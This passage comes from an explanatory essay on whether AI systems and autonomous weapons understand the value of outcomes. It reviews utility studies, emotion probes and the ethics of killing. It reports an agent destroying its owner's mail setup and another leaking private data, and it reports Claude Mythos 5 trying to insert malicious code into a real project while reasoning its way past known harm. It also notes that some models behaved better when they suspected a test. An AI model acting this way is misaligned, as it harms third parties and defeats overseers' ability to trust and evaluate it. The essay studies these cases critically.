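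EVR may also owe much of his moral knowledge to the 35 years before his operation. Schneider and Koenigs report that people who suffer similar damage in infancy or early childhood approve of worse acts, including violence for selfish ends, than people who suffer it as adults. One explanation is that adult patients still rely on moral understanding they developed before the damage. The finding doesn't prove that moral understanding has to begin with feeling, because the damaged region also contributes to memory and to imagining the future.

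EVR's case also does not show that a machine without feelings must choose badly. A simple program with no understanding of what money is for would do better than EVR if it took ten cards from each deck, averaged the results, and stayed with whichever deck had the highest average. At the rates in the table, it would break even on the first 40 cards and win $25 a card on the other 60, finishing $1,500 ahead.

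EVR can explain why a choice would be a mistake and then make it anyway, whereas the program always follows its scores but can't explain why anyone would want to win. The imaginary weapon that counts deaths is like the program, because it always acts on its highest score. A stronger link between judging options and acting might have helped EVR, but it wouldn't help the weapon understand why the deaths matter.

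## Do language models understand the value of the outcomes they choose between?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain why a death would be bad, which the weapon that counts deaths can't do. Engineers train them on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. If you describe the truck taking a generator to a hospital without power, a current model can explain why destroying the truck could kill patients. It can make the same point about a truck full of insulin, although nobody gave it a rule about insulin.

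This looks a lot like understanding value. It also seems to meet Alison Hills's test, since the model can explain why an act is wrong and draw the right conclusion about similar acts. But its training text contains many explanations of why death is bad, so the model may have learned how people talk about value without understanding it.

### What would count as more than talk?

Suppose a student explains well why it is wrong to read a friend's diary, but his teacher suspects that he has memorised the answer. She could reword the question, ask about something the textbook doesn't cover, such as a friend's unlocked phone, or wait and see what he does when he finds a diary on the bus.

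Researchers can test whether language models understand value by checking whether their judgements stay consistent across wordings, extend to new cases, and match their actions. None of these tests is decisive, because people who understand value sometimes fail them. People's survey answers depend on the wording of the question, and many smokers keep smoking even though they know it harms them.

A system can also pass a consistency test without understanding value. A weapon that counts deaths is completely consistent, since its scores don't depend on anyone's wording. Transfer to new situations is better evidence of understanding, but a model may have read about so many situations that it is hard to find one that is new to it.

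### Do a model's preferences form an order?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave a model two outcomes at a time and told it to say which it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case the model favoured whichever option came first.

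A model might pick the parrot nine times out of ten, so the researchers needed a method that allows for some randomness. They treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the means are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, and the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

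Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves.

Another experiment bears more directly on whether models grasp *why* an outcome matters. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which one starting situation was more likely than another to end well, for example with a 70% chance instead of 20%. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting situations matched where those tended to lead. When they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the match disappeared. So the models seem to have ranked some situations as means to an end, using what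 they had learned about causes and effects.

The basic result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices seven models made about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing.

An orderly set of preferences is still weak evidence of understanding, because even a lookup table can meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It matters more whether the preferences guide anything besides answers of "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which one painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but naming a painting is still only giving an answer. *When Preferences Fail to Become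 Incentives* uses such rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

### How much does the wording matter?

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how many lives in one country GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade for one life in another. They fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. That is roughly the rate of exchange they found.

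On such a curve, saving 100 people instead of 10 adds no more utility than saving 10 instead of one. This would be strange for someone who understood that the hundredth person has as much to lose as the first, though many people also respond weakly to large numbers.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the method had produced the ranking of countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

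This is a serious objection to the claim that the model has a settled view about whose lives are worth more. If a researcher forced a woman to choose between saving ten Belgians and ten Danes, she would name one group, but it would be unfair to report her answer as her opinion of Danes.

But the neutral answers may not be a better guide. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if asked outright, and its makers may have trained it to do so. Khan and colleagues also averaged the model's ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they didn't test whether a neutral option would remove a ten-to-one trade.

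Their other experiments found instability in all five models they tested. In one, the models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Listing the answers in reverse order, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries. In another, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Requiring the models to give reasons before their ratings changed some ratings a lot. If the models had already been relying on reasons, writing them down should have made less difference.

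A model's choices can also vary with wording for reasons other than a failure to understand the outcomes. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study of the trolley dilemma, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The earlier study suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models favoured saving more people and that GPT-4o differed. But its prompt asked for advice, which can lead to refusals or answers that aim to please the user, and the models may have recognised the famous dilemma. With a prompt that avoided both problems, GPT-4o favoured saving more people in 99% to 100% of its answers, as the reasoning models did.

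A doctor may refuse to tell a stranger on the phone whether to stop taking a drug, but answer the same question in a lecture. Her view of the drug hasn't changed, but the situations call for different answers. Some of the instability in language models' answers may have a similar explanation. The effect of reversing a list of answers is harder to explain this way, because their order gives no reason to choose a different one.

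### Are there values or emotions inside the model?

Researchers can examine the numbers inside a model as it processes text instead of relying on its answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula, called a *probe*, to predict an outcome's utility from these numbers while the model read a description of that outcome alone. In the larger models, the probe predicted the models' choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices.

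This is fairly good evidence that the models contain part of what a value representation requires, since the probe finds the information before the model has a choice to make. But a value representation must also influence the model's choices, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reviews work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. When they manipulated these representations, the model's behaviour changed, and they concluded that it has "functional emotions". They left open whether it is conscious.

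The review is more sceptical. In animals, an emotion such as fear changes attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. The representations in Claude influence its output but don't have all of these effects.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises the question of whose emotions a language model represents. A model can represent fear because a character in a story is afraid, or because the user is. Changing that representation will change the text even if the fear isn't the model's own, because the representation helps the model predict what people write about frightened characters. To show that an emotion belongs to the model, researchers would need to find states that track the model's own history and circumstances and that human writing about emotions doesn't fully explain.

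The same doubt applies to the utilities. A model might represent how much people would generally like a pet parrot, and use that to answer a question about what "you" would prefer. It would then contain good information about human values but have no preference about parrots. This possibility casts less doubt on whether the model understands value than on whether it values anything. A nurse can understand how much a visit means to her patient without wanting the visit for herself. Part of the dispute between Véliz and Semler is whether a model that feels nothing could have such understanding.

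### An agent that destroyed its own mail setup

Companies now connect language models to email, files and other tools so the models can act as well as answer questions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which 20 AI researchers interacted with such agents and tried to make them fail.

One agent, Ash, managed email for its owner. A researcher who was not the owner emailed Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After looking for alternatives, it proposed resetting the whole mail setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved. Ash checked with her again, and after she approved a second time, it wiped the setup.

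Ash lost access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall everything by hand. The email itself was still on the mail company's website, because Ash had deleted only its local setup. The next day Ash published a long post about the incident, so more people learned that there had been a secret.

Ash failed partly because it was wrong about what the reset would delete. Shapira and colleagues suggest that it could simply have asked the researcher to change her password. They think Ash lacked common sense about how its actions would affect the wider system, including the owner's use of the mail.

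Ash called the reset "nuclear", which suggests that the model represented it as drastic in some way, and it sensibly asked for confirmation. But it asked the researcher, who had nothing to lose. Someone who understood why people ask permission before destroying things would have asked the owner, whose mail was at risk.

Another agent's failure looks even more like following a rule without grasping the reason for it. The agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent everything, including the Social Security number, bank details and medical information.

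In other cases the agents did better. For example, they refused to help fake the sender of an email and resisted some attempts at manipulation. Because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, we can't infer from these failures how often such agents go wrong.

### Judging an attack harmful and attacking anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software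 project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the project's maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They recreated the situation without internet access, starting from the written summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks. They added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

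With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. A seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack.

The size of the gap depends on what the models are asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models clearly answered yes in situations where they attacked anyway.

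One explanation is that the models were mistaken about the facts while they worked. Someone who shoots at what he thinks is a dummy may value human life as much as anyone does. Anthropic had already investigated four incidents in which this excuse was stronger, because the models had been told, falsely, that they were in a simulation without internet access.

The excuse is weaker here because the added information was true. Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many real programmers use them. All the bad arguments favoured that conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a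 task, but they lacked the information about training to test this.

Depending on the model, visible reasoning included explicit thoughts about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 different simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

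| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
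| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever carried out the attack, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because it predicted that the attack would fail. It resembles the little boy who refrains from hitting his brother only because he fears the consequences. GPT-5.5 might have attacked an easier target.

The newest Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, and they may have behaved well for that reason. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that the results it was getting were fake, and it might have attacked less often if it had believed the exercise was real. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its behaviour.

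Chai and Railton think a safe AI agent needs to be able to recognise harms to others and to give those harms weight in its own decisions. Mythos 5 could often recognise such harms when asked to, but in these experiments it rarely gave them weight in its decisions.

### Would reasons work better than rules?

One of the AISI experiments suggests that a plain prohibition can stop a model from attacking when information about harm does not. When the researchers kept all 16 additions and added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The facts about who would get hurt had made no difference, though an agent that understood why the attack was wrong shouldn't have needed the instruction.

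Anthropic has been trying to teach its models the reasons for acting in certain ways, as well as rules. In January 2026, *Claude's new constitution* announced a document that the company uses to train its general-access models. The document replaces an earlier version's list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

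It is reasonable to hope that training on explanations will help a model apply a rule to new cases. A model that has learned only "never reveal a Social Security number" may forward an email that contains one, and learning why the number is private would give it a reason that also applies to the email. But the training might improve only the model's explanations, and Mythos 5 could already explain that its attack would harm someone.

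Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same examples of good behaviour, giving one copy reasons for the behaviour and the other only rules, and then giving both copies tasks that neither the rules nor the examples covered. The AISI results can't settle this, because the models differ in many ways besides how their makers explained things to them. The prohibition experiment tested the effect of what a model reads during one task, and training may work differently.

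### Partial understanding, or none?

People who think that language models understand nothing about value say the gap between judgement and action arises because a model simply continues a text in a suitable way. It gives a thoughtful answer when asked whether an attack would hurt someone, and it produces the next step in the hack when it is partway through a record of a hacking contest. On this view, there is no conflict inside the model, because it never held a view about the attack that its behaviour could contradict.

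*Functional Emotion Without Character* cites Boisseau's argument that language models don't imitate anyone. Boisseau holds that an imitator needs behaviour of its own that the imitation departs from, as an actor playing a murderer has. A language model has no such behaviour, he argues, so people use it to manufacture imitations. Chai and Railton similarly hold that chatbots have no unified self and only simulate traits such as supportiveness.

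This explanation fits almost any result. If a model holds back from an attack because the attack would hurt someone, that can also count as a suitable continuation. Predicting text doesn't rule out understanding, just as the firing of a nurse's neurons doesn't rule out hers. To predict what a thoughtful person would write about thousands of unfamiliar dilemmas, a model may need to represent what is at stake in them and how the stakes compare.

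On the other reading, models have a partial understanding of value that they often fail to use. They can weigh a new case well when a question draws attention to it, but during a long task they may overlook it or reason it away. Similarly, a manager who would condemn a dangerous shortcut in a training seminar may approve it on the last day of a late project, and we would normally say that he understood the danger but ignored it.

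Unlike Mythos 5, the manager would probably hesitate if someone told him that a worker was standing under the load. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 that sort of reminder up to 16 times, and it carried on. If understanding an outcome's value requires being ready to change course when the outcome is at stake, Mythos 5 lacked that understanding during those attacks. But if it requires only being able to recognise and explain what is at stake in a new case, the model had a good deal of it, because its answers improved as it received more information about the maintainer.

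Partial understanding is the more plausible explanation of the models' answers, because they extend reasons to new cases too well to be just repeating memorised phrases, even though trivial changes of wording can still disrupt their answers. The case for partial understanding is much weaker when the models act, and it varies from one model to another. To test this, researchers could present the contest as ordinary office work while keeping the facts about who would get hurt. If the models stopped attacking, their choices would seem to depend more on the kind of text than on the harm. If a model took care in both settings, without suspecting a test, it would be much harder to dismiss its judgements as mere talk.

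## What follows if a weapon that kills does not understand the value of a life?

There is no evidence that the drone that killed three people at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia understood the value of their lives at all. Even someone who thinks language models partly understand value can accept that the weapons known to have killed people do not. Critics conclude that using such weapons is wrong, or that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause, while defenders point out that bullets don't understand anything either.

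### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments against autonomous weapons in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons". One is that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules for a computer to follow. Even John Stuart Mill, who based morality on a single principle, thought that almost every rule of conduct needs exceptions. A weapon that runs on rules will therefore encounter cases that its rules handle badly, such as a truck taking a generator to a hospital.

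That argument is weaker now than it was in 2015. Purves and colleagues had in mind weapons that could not hold a conversation, but language models can explain what is at stake in cases nobody wrote a rule for.

Their other argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake:

1. Whoever kills in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes either a belief and a desire, or the ability to see a consideration as counting in favour of an action.
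3. Machines have neither.
4. So an autonomous weapon can't kill for the right reasons.
5. So there is a serious objection to using one, though other considerations can outweigh it.

The first step has a long history. Since Augustine, many writers on just war have held that a ruler must go to war with the right intention. Purves and colleagues apply a similar requirement to the people who do the killing. We care about a police officer's motives even when she is on duty. An officer who makes a lawful arrest only because she despises the suspect's religion has done something wrong, even though the suspect belongs in a cell. This example counts against the objection that soldiers' private motives don't matter because they act for the state.

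Butlin's work on planners casts doubt on the third step. If a planner can act for reasons, a weapon that predicted the results of its attacks might destroy a radar because doing so would serve its goal. But that wouldn't be the right kind of reason for killing the radar's crew. If anything justifies killing them, it is something like the danger they pose to people who have a right to defend themselves. A planner whose goal was to destroy radars would work just as well for the side that started the war.

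### The racist and the sociopath

Purves and colleagues support the first step with two imaginary soldiers. One hates everyone of a certain ethnicity and has always wanted to kill them. When a neighbouring state where many of them live invades his country, he eagerly enlists. He kills only enemy soldiers he may lawfully kill, but he kills each one out of hatred.

The other soldier is a sociopath. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never sees the harm a shot would do as a reason not to fire. He obeys the laws of war because he is ordered to. Purves and colleagues expect us to be uneasy about sending either man to fight, and they think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

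Real armies already contain some sociopaths, since recruiters can't always detect them. Purves and colleagues reply that knowing a few will slip through is very different from adopting a policy of sending many of them to war. They also don't think such a policy is any easier to justify because a sociopath, like a machine, would come home without psychological scars from his choices.

The racist is a weaker comparison than the sociopath, because he acts for a terrible reason and the weapon may have no reason at all. But some of our unease about the sociopath probably comes from doubting that he will keep obeying the rules. We can set that doubt aside by considering a surgeon who feels nothing for her patients and operates only because she likes solving puzzles. If she saved more lives than anyone else in the hospital, most patients would ask for her.

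Perhaps reasons matter more when someone takes a life than when someone saves one. We rarely ask a rescuer to justify herself, but a killer owes the victim a justification, and "it made no difference to me whether you died" isn't one. This plausibly explains why the sociopath troubles us more than the surgeon. It is less clear that a machine can owe anyone a justification.

### Bombs, shells and clever landmines

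An artillery shell has no reasons, yet people don't usually object to shells on that ground. The obvious explanation is that the gunner has reasons, and the shell only carries out her decision. A defender of autonomous weapons can say the same about the officer who launches a Harpy drone. He may have an excellent reason for attacking radars in that valley, even though he doesn't know which one it will find.

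Purves and colleagues think the difference lies in who chooses. They consider a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians, and concede that their argument implies an objection to it that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine. Only the clever mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They don't conclude that armies should keep using ordinary mines, which kill children as well as soldiers. The clever mine would be a moral improvement in that respect, and they say we have to weigh the improvement against the objection.

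The concession is sensible, but it makes the objection look strange. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. If an engineer adds a sensor that makes it spare children, the objection implies that the mine has acquired a moral fault. The argument seems to work only if a machine can be enough of an agent for its lack of good reasons to matter without being enough of one to have any reasons.

A better version of the argument is that people do wrong if they arrange a killing so that nobody acts for the right reasons when it matters who dies. The strength of the objection then depends on how much they leave the weapon to decide. An officer who sends a drone to destroy radars in an empty valley has already decided nearly everything that matters. If he sends a weapon to take control of a town by whatever attacks it selects, his reasons for wanting the town don't explain why a particular man had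 to die. This version also counts against a gunner who shells a whole neighbourhood without knowing who lives there, which seems right.

### Is it worse to die by algorithm?

Purves and colleagues are mainly concerned with why the killer acts, while the dignity argument starts from what the victim is owed. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, brought this argument to prominence as the UN's expert on unlawful killings. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he called on governments to suspend work on these weapons. He held that a human being should decide on each use of lethal force and bear the weight of each life lost. On this argument, a machine reduces its target to data, and a person whose life depends on it can't appeal to its humanity.

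The philosopher Peter Asaro gave a more legal version in 2012. People have a right not to be killed arbitrarily, and Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified. He compared this to a trial. Even if a computer reached the correct verdict more often than a jury, a defendant could object that nobody had judged her case. The ICRC relied on similar ideas in a 2018 paper on ethics and autonomous weapons, which held that how people come to be killed matters, not only whether they are.

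Soldiers, unlike courts, rarely give anyone a hearing. A bomber crew can't accept a surrender from a man on the ground, and a sniper may know nothing about her target except his uniform. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim as an individual, most killing in modern war violates it. Asaro could accept that conclusion, but the argument would then be an objection to long-range warfare in general, with autonomous weapons as only one example.

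A more modest version is that autonomous weapons remove the possibility of mercy. Zárdai describes an American patrol in Afghanistan approaching a house where Taliban fighters had stayed. The family sent out a young girl to tend the animals and look for the soldiers. The soldiers expected an ambush and could have treated her as a lawful target, since she was gathering information that endangered them. They held their fire and dispersed. Zárdai thinks compassion probably played a part, because the rules didn't forbid them to shoot.

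Engineers could program a weapon never to fire at children, but that rule wouldn't cover an exhausted soldier bathing in a river. The law allows his enemies to kill him, yet many soldiers have found they couldn't shoot someone in that position. Catrin Misselhorn, a German philosopher who works on machine ethics, argues that even when killing in war is permissible, soldiers have no moral duty to kill a particular enemy, so there should be someone who is free to refrain.

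### Would soldiers do better?

In "The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons" (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he has decided to do. Heller uses decades of psychological research to argue that real people in combat see what they expect to see, rely on crude mental shortcuts, and kill out of fear or revenge.

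The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a more optimistic case for machines, because a robot doesn't have to protect itself and can wait for confirmation that the object in someone's hand is a gun. It also won't panic or avenge a friend. Arkin proposed a component called an *ethical governor*, which would block any attack that broke the laws of war. He also cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians deserve to be treated with dignity and respect.

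These replies are a serious challenge to anyone who assumes that having a human fire the weapon guarantees moral judgement. They are less effective against the claim that someone should at least be able to exercise it. The patrol in Afghanistan may have been unusual, but replacing soldiers with machines would rule out such cases.

Arkin's prediction also remains unconfirmed. The attack in Zaporizhzhia doesn't support it, but we can't infer from one attack how often such weapons make mistakes, and the attack's planners may not have cared about civilians. A fair test would compare many similar attacks by soldiers and machines under commanders trying to obey the law.

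If autonomous weapons killed far fewer bystanders than soldiers would, Purves and colleagues would not disagree with Arkin about using them. Suppose commanders could carry out a raid with soldiers, who would be expected to kill ten bystanders, or with autonomous weapons. If the weapons would kill nine, the fact that they don't act for the right reasons might be enough to favour sending soldiers. If the weapons would kill two, it would be very hard to justify eight more deaths to the victims' families on the grounds that soldiers kill for better reasons. Purves and colleagues don't say how much weight their objection should carry, so it can't settle the cases in between.

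### Too unlike us, or too much like us

Zárdai argues that the builders of these weapons face a dilemma. If a machine's capacities are very different from ours, it can't make moral judgements or bear responsibility, so nobody should let it decide to kill. If its capacities are similar enough to ours, it can value things, care about others and suffer, so it would be cruel to manufacture it only to send it to war.

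The second half of the dilemma holds even if the machine is never mistreated in battle. A human soldier may be saving for a business or looking forward to going home, but a machine built for war would have no life outside it. Zárdai compares making such beings to creating slaves. Such a machine might not even be useful, because with a psychology like ours it could get bored, lose its temper or want to desert.

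Zárdai makes an exception for simple weapons if their operators fully understand how the weapons choose targets and can explain it to a court. A Harpy might qualify. The dilemma therefore applies to complex machines whose decisions nobody can properly explain. Zárdai thinks arming them would be an enormous risk, since we wouldn't understand their goals.

This dilemma may be avoidable. Zárdai assumes that a machine with every other capacity for moral responsibility would also be phenomenally conscious. If Semler is right that a moral agent could feel nothing, a robot could decide whether an attack was justified without suffering when sent to war. On Véliz's view, no such robot is possible.

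Even if Semler is right, a robot that was a good moral agent might be an inconvenient weapon, because it could conclude that the war was unjust and refuse to fight.

### Who is to blame?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI knows that they want to surrender, and kills them because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or perhaps to frighten others. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

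Sparrow argues that there may be nobody to charge in the robot's case. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Sparrow considers three candidates:

| Who might be responsible | Why | Sparrow's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer | She designed the machine | It learns from experience, so she could neither predict nor control what it did |
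| The commander | He sent it into battle | If it really chose its own target, he didn't control the choice |
| The machine | It made the decision | Nobody can punish it unless it can suffer |

Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person did it.

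Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes his own decisions, so his commander doesn't fully control him, but the child doesn't understand what he is doing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects these weapons to stay in this position for the foreseeable future, independent enough to weaken their commanders' responsibility but unable to take it on themselves.

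A machine could be a fit subject for punishment only if it could suffer in a way that mattered to us, so that we would owe it an apology for punishing it by mistake. But then we would also have to mourn it when it died in battle, and armies want robots partly so that they don't have to mourn anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues on practical grounds that engineers have good reason to build robots that respond properly to blame, because robots that have to tell soldiers from civilians will sometimes get it wrong. Responding to blame might make the robots better at their job, but it would probably not satisfy a widow who wanted justice.

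Sparrow's argument is about machines that don't exist yet. He accepts that the officer who launches an existing autonomous weapon is responsible for what it hits, just as the officer would be for a shell that lands in the wrong place. He also assumes that future weapons will have something like beliefs, desires and reasons, which Purves and colleagues deny.

### The weapon as a tool

The simplest reply to Sparrow is that an autonomous weapon is a tool and its users do the killing. Robillard thinks the machine makes no decision that comes between the commander and the deaths.

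A commander can be responsible for a weapon's killings even if the weapon is an agent. A man who lets an attack dog loose in a crowded park doesn't know whom it will bite. The dog is a minimal agent, and it picks the victim. We still blame the man, because he released it knowing what might happen.

Sparrow would say that it is unfair to hold a commander responsible when he had every reason to trust his weapon. If the weapon had behaved well for years and then massacred prisoners, we couldn't call him a murderer. That is true, but it may matter less than Sparrow thinks. If such massacres were common, commanders would know about them, and launching the weapon would be reckless. If they were very rare, they would resemble the accidents that Sparrow admits can happen in any war without making it unjust.

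The remaining gap is a difference in what people are guilty of. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of enlisting children under 15 and using them to fight. It did not convict him of each killing those children committed. Similarly, a court might convict an officer of recklessly launching a weapon, even though nobody had decided to kill the prisoners. That would be enough for some relatives, but others would feel that the most important question, why anyone wanted their son dead, had no answer.

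In "Artificial Morality" (2018), Misselhorn argues that a machine can be a moral agent in a limited sense if it has states that function as moral beliefs and desires. Without consciousness or free will, it isn't a full moral agent and can't be responsible for anything. But such a machine can still make it harder to hold people responsible. Following Sparrow, she describes a case in which a weapon breaks the law though nobody programmed it to, could have foreseen that it would, or could control it after launch.

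Under these conditions, much depends on foresight. The operators of the Zaporizhzhia drones apparently had no control after launch, but they had reportedly sent the drones to a gas station in a city, where anyone could have foreseen that people might be nearby. The drones' autonomy doesn't make it unfair to blame whoever sent them.

The same questions arise about praise. Purves and colleagues note that there might be nobody to thank if a weapon did something admirable, such as calling off an attack to spare a bus full of children. They find this "merit gap" much less worrying, perhaps because nobody has a grievance when a good deed goes unrewarded.

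### Do moral prohibitions apply to robots?

If a weapon isn't an agent, some moral prohibitions seem not to apply to it. Many people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five. In "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017), Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that prohibitions like this one apply only to agents. Zárdai cites them for the view that a robot isn't an agent in the relevant sense unless it is conscious. On this view, a robot that lacks consciousness can't violate a prohibition, any more than an avalanche can, but some of its movements would still have better results than others. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves therefore conclude that robots should act as if only results mattered, even if that is a false theory of how people should act.

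Suppose a drone could stop a truck bomb from reaching a market only by destroying a bridge while a hiker was crossing it. A soldier might be forbidden to kill the hiker. On this view, that prohibition doesn't apply to the drone, so it would be best if it destroyed the bridge.

Talbot and colleagues add that the people who build robots are agents, so the prohibitions apply to them. Armies would therefore not escape morality by using robots. It can be wrong to build a robot even if it would do what had the best results. An engineer who writes a program to kill hikers whenever this saves more lives has planned those deaths, much like someone who sets a trap.

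Talbot and colleagues also argue that some kinds of uncertainty about which moral theory is correct can make it permissible, or even obligatory, for engineers to build a robot that follows a moral view they believe is false.

The argument creates a problem for the earlier one, which Jenkins and Purves also helped to write. If moral requirements on agents don't apply to robots, then neither does the requirement to kill for the right reasons, and a weapon does nothing wrong by killing without reasons. The objection can then apply only to the people who use the weapon. That version is better, but it makes the comparison with the sociopathic soldier less relevant, because the soldier is an agent and we can object to what he does.

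### What states agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026 the 128 countries that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, expects the work to clarify which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states could regulate.

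The countries did not decide whether the result would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that every country had to agree, and that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to negotiating one.

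The decision left the governments' expert group with a basis for further work. A UN transcript records that the group had agreed on a set of elements for an instrument and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. It wants rules that preserve what it calls meaningful human control over the use of force. On 24 November, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took this demand to the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) statement was headed with the principle that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

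Since 2021 the ICRC has also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, called on governments to return to the idea of a specific ban on weapons that target people.

### Does the law need to know whether a weapon is an agent?

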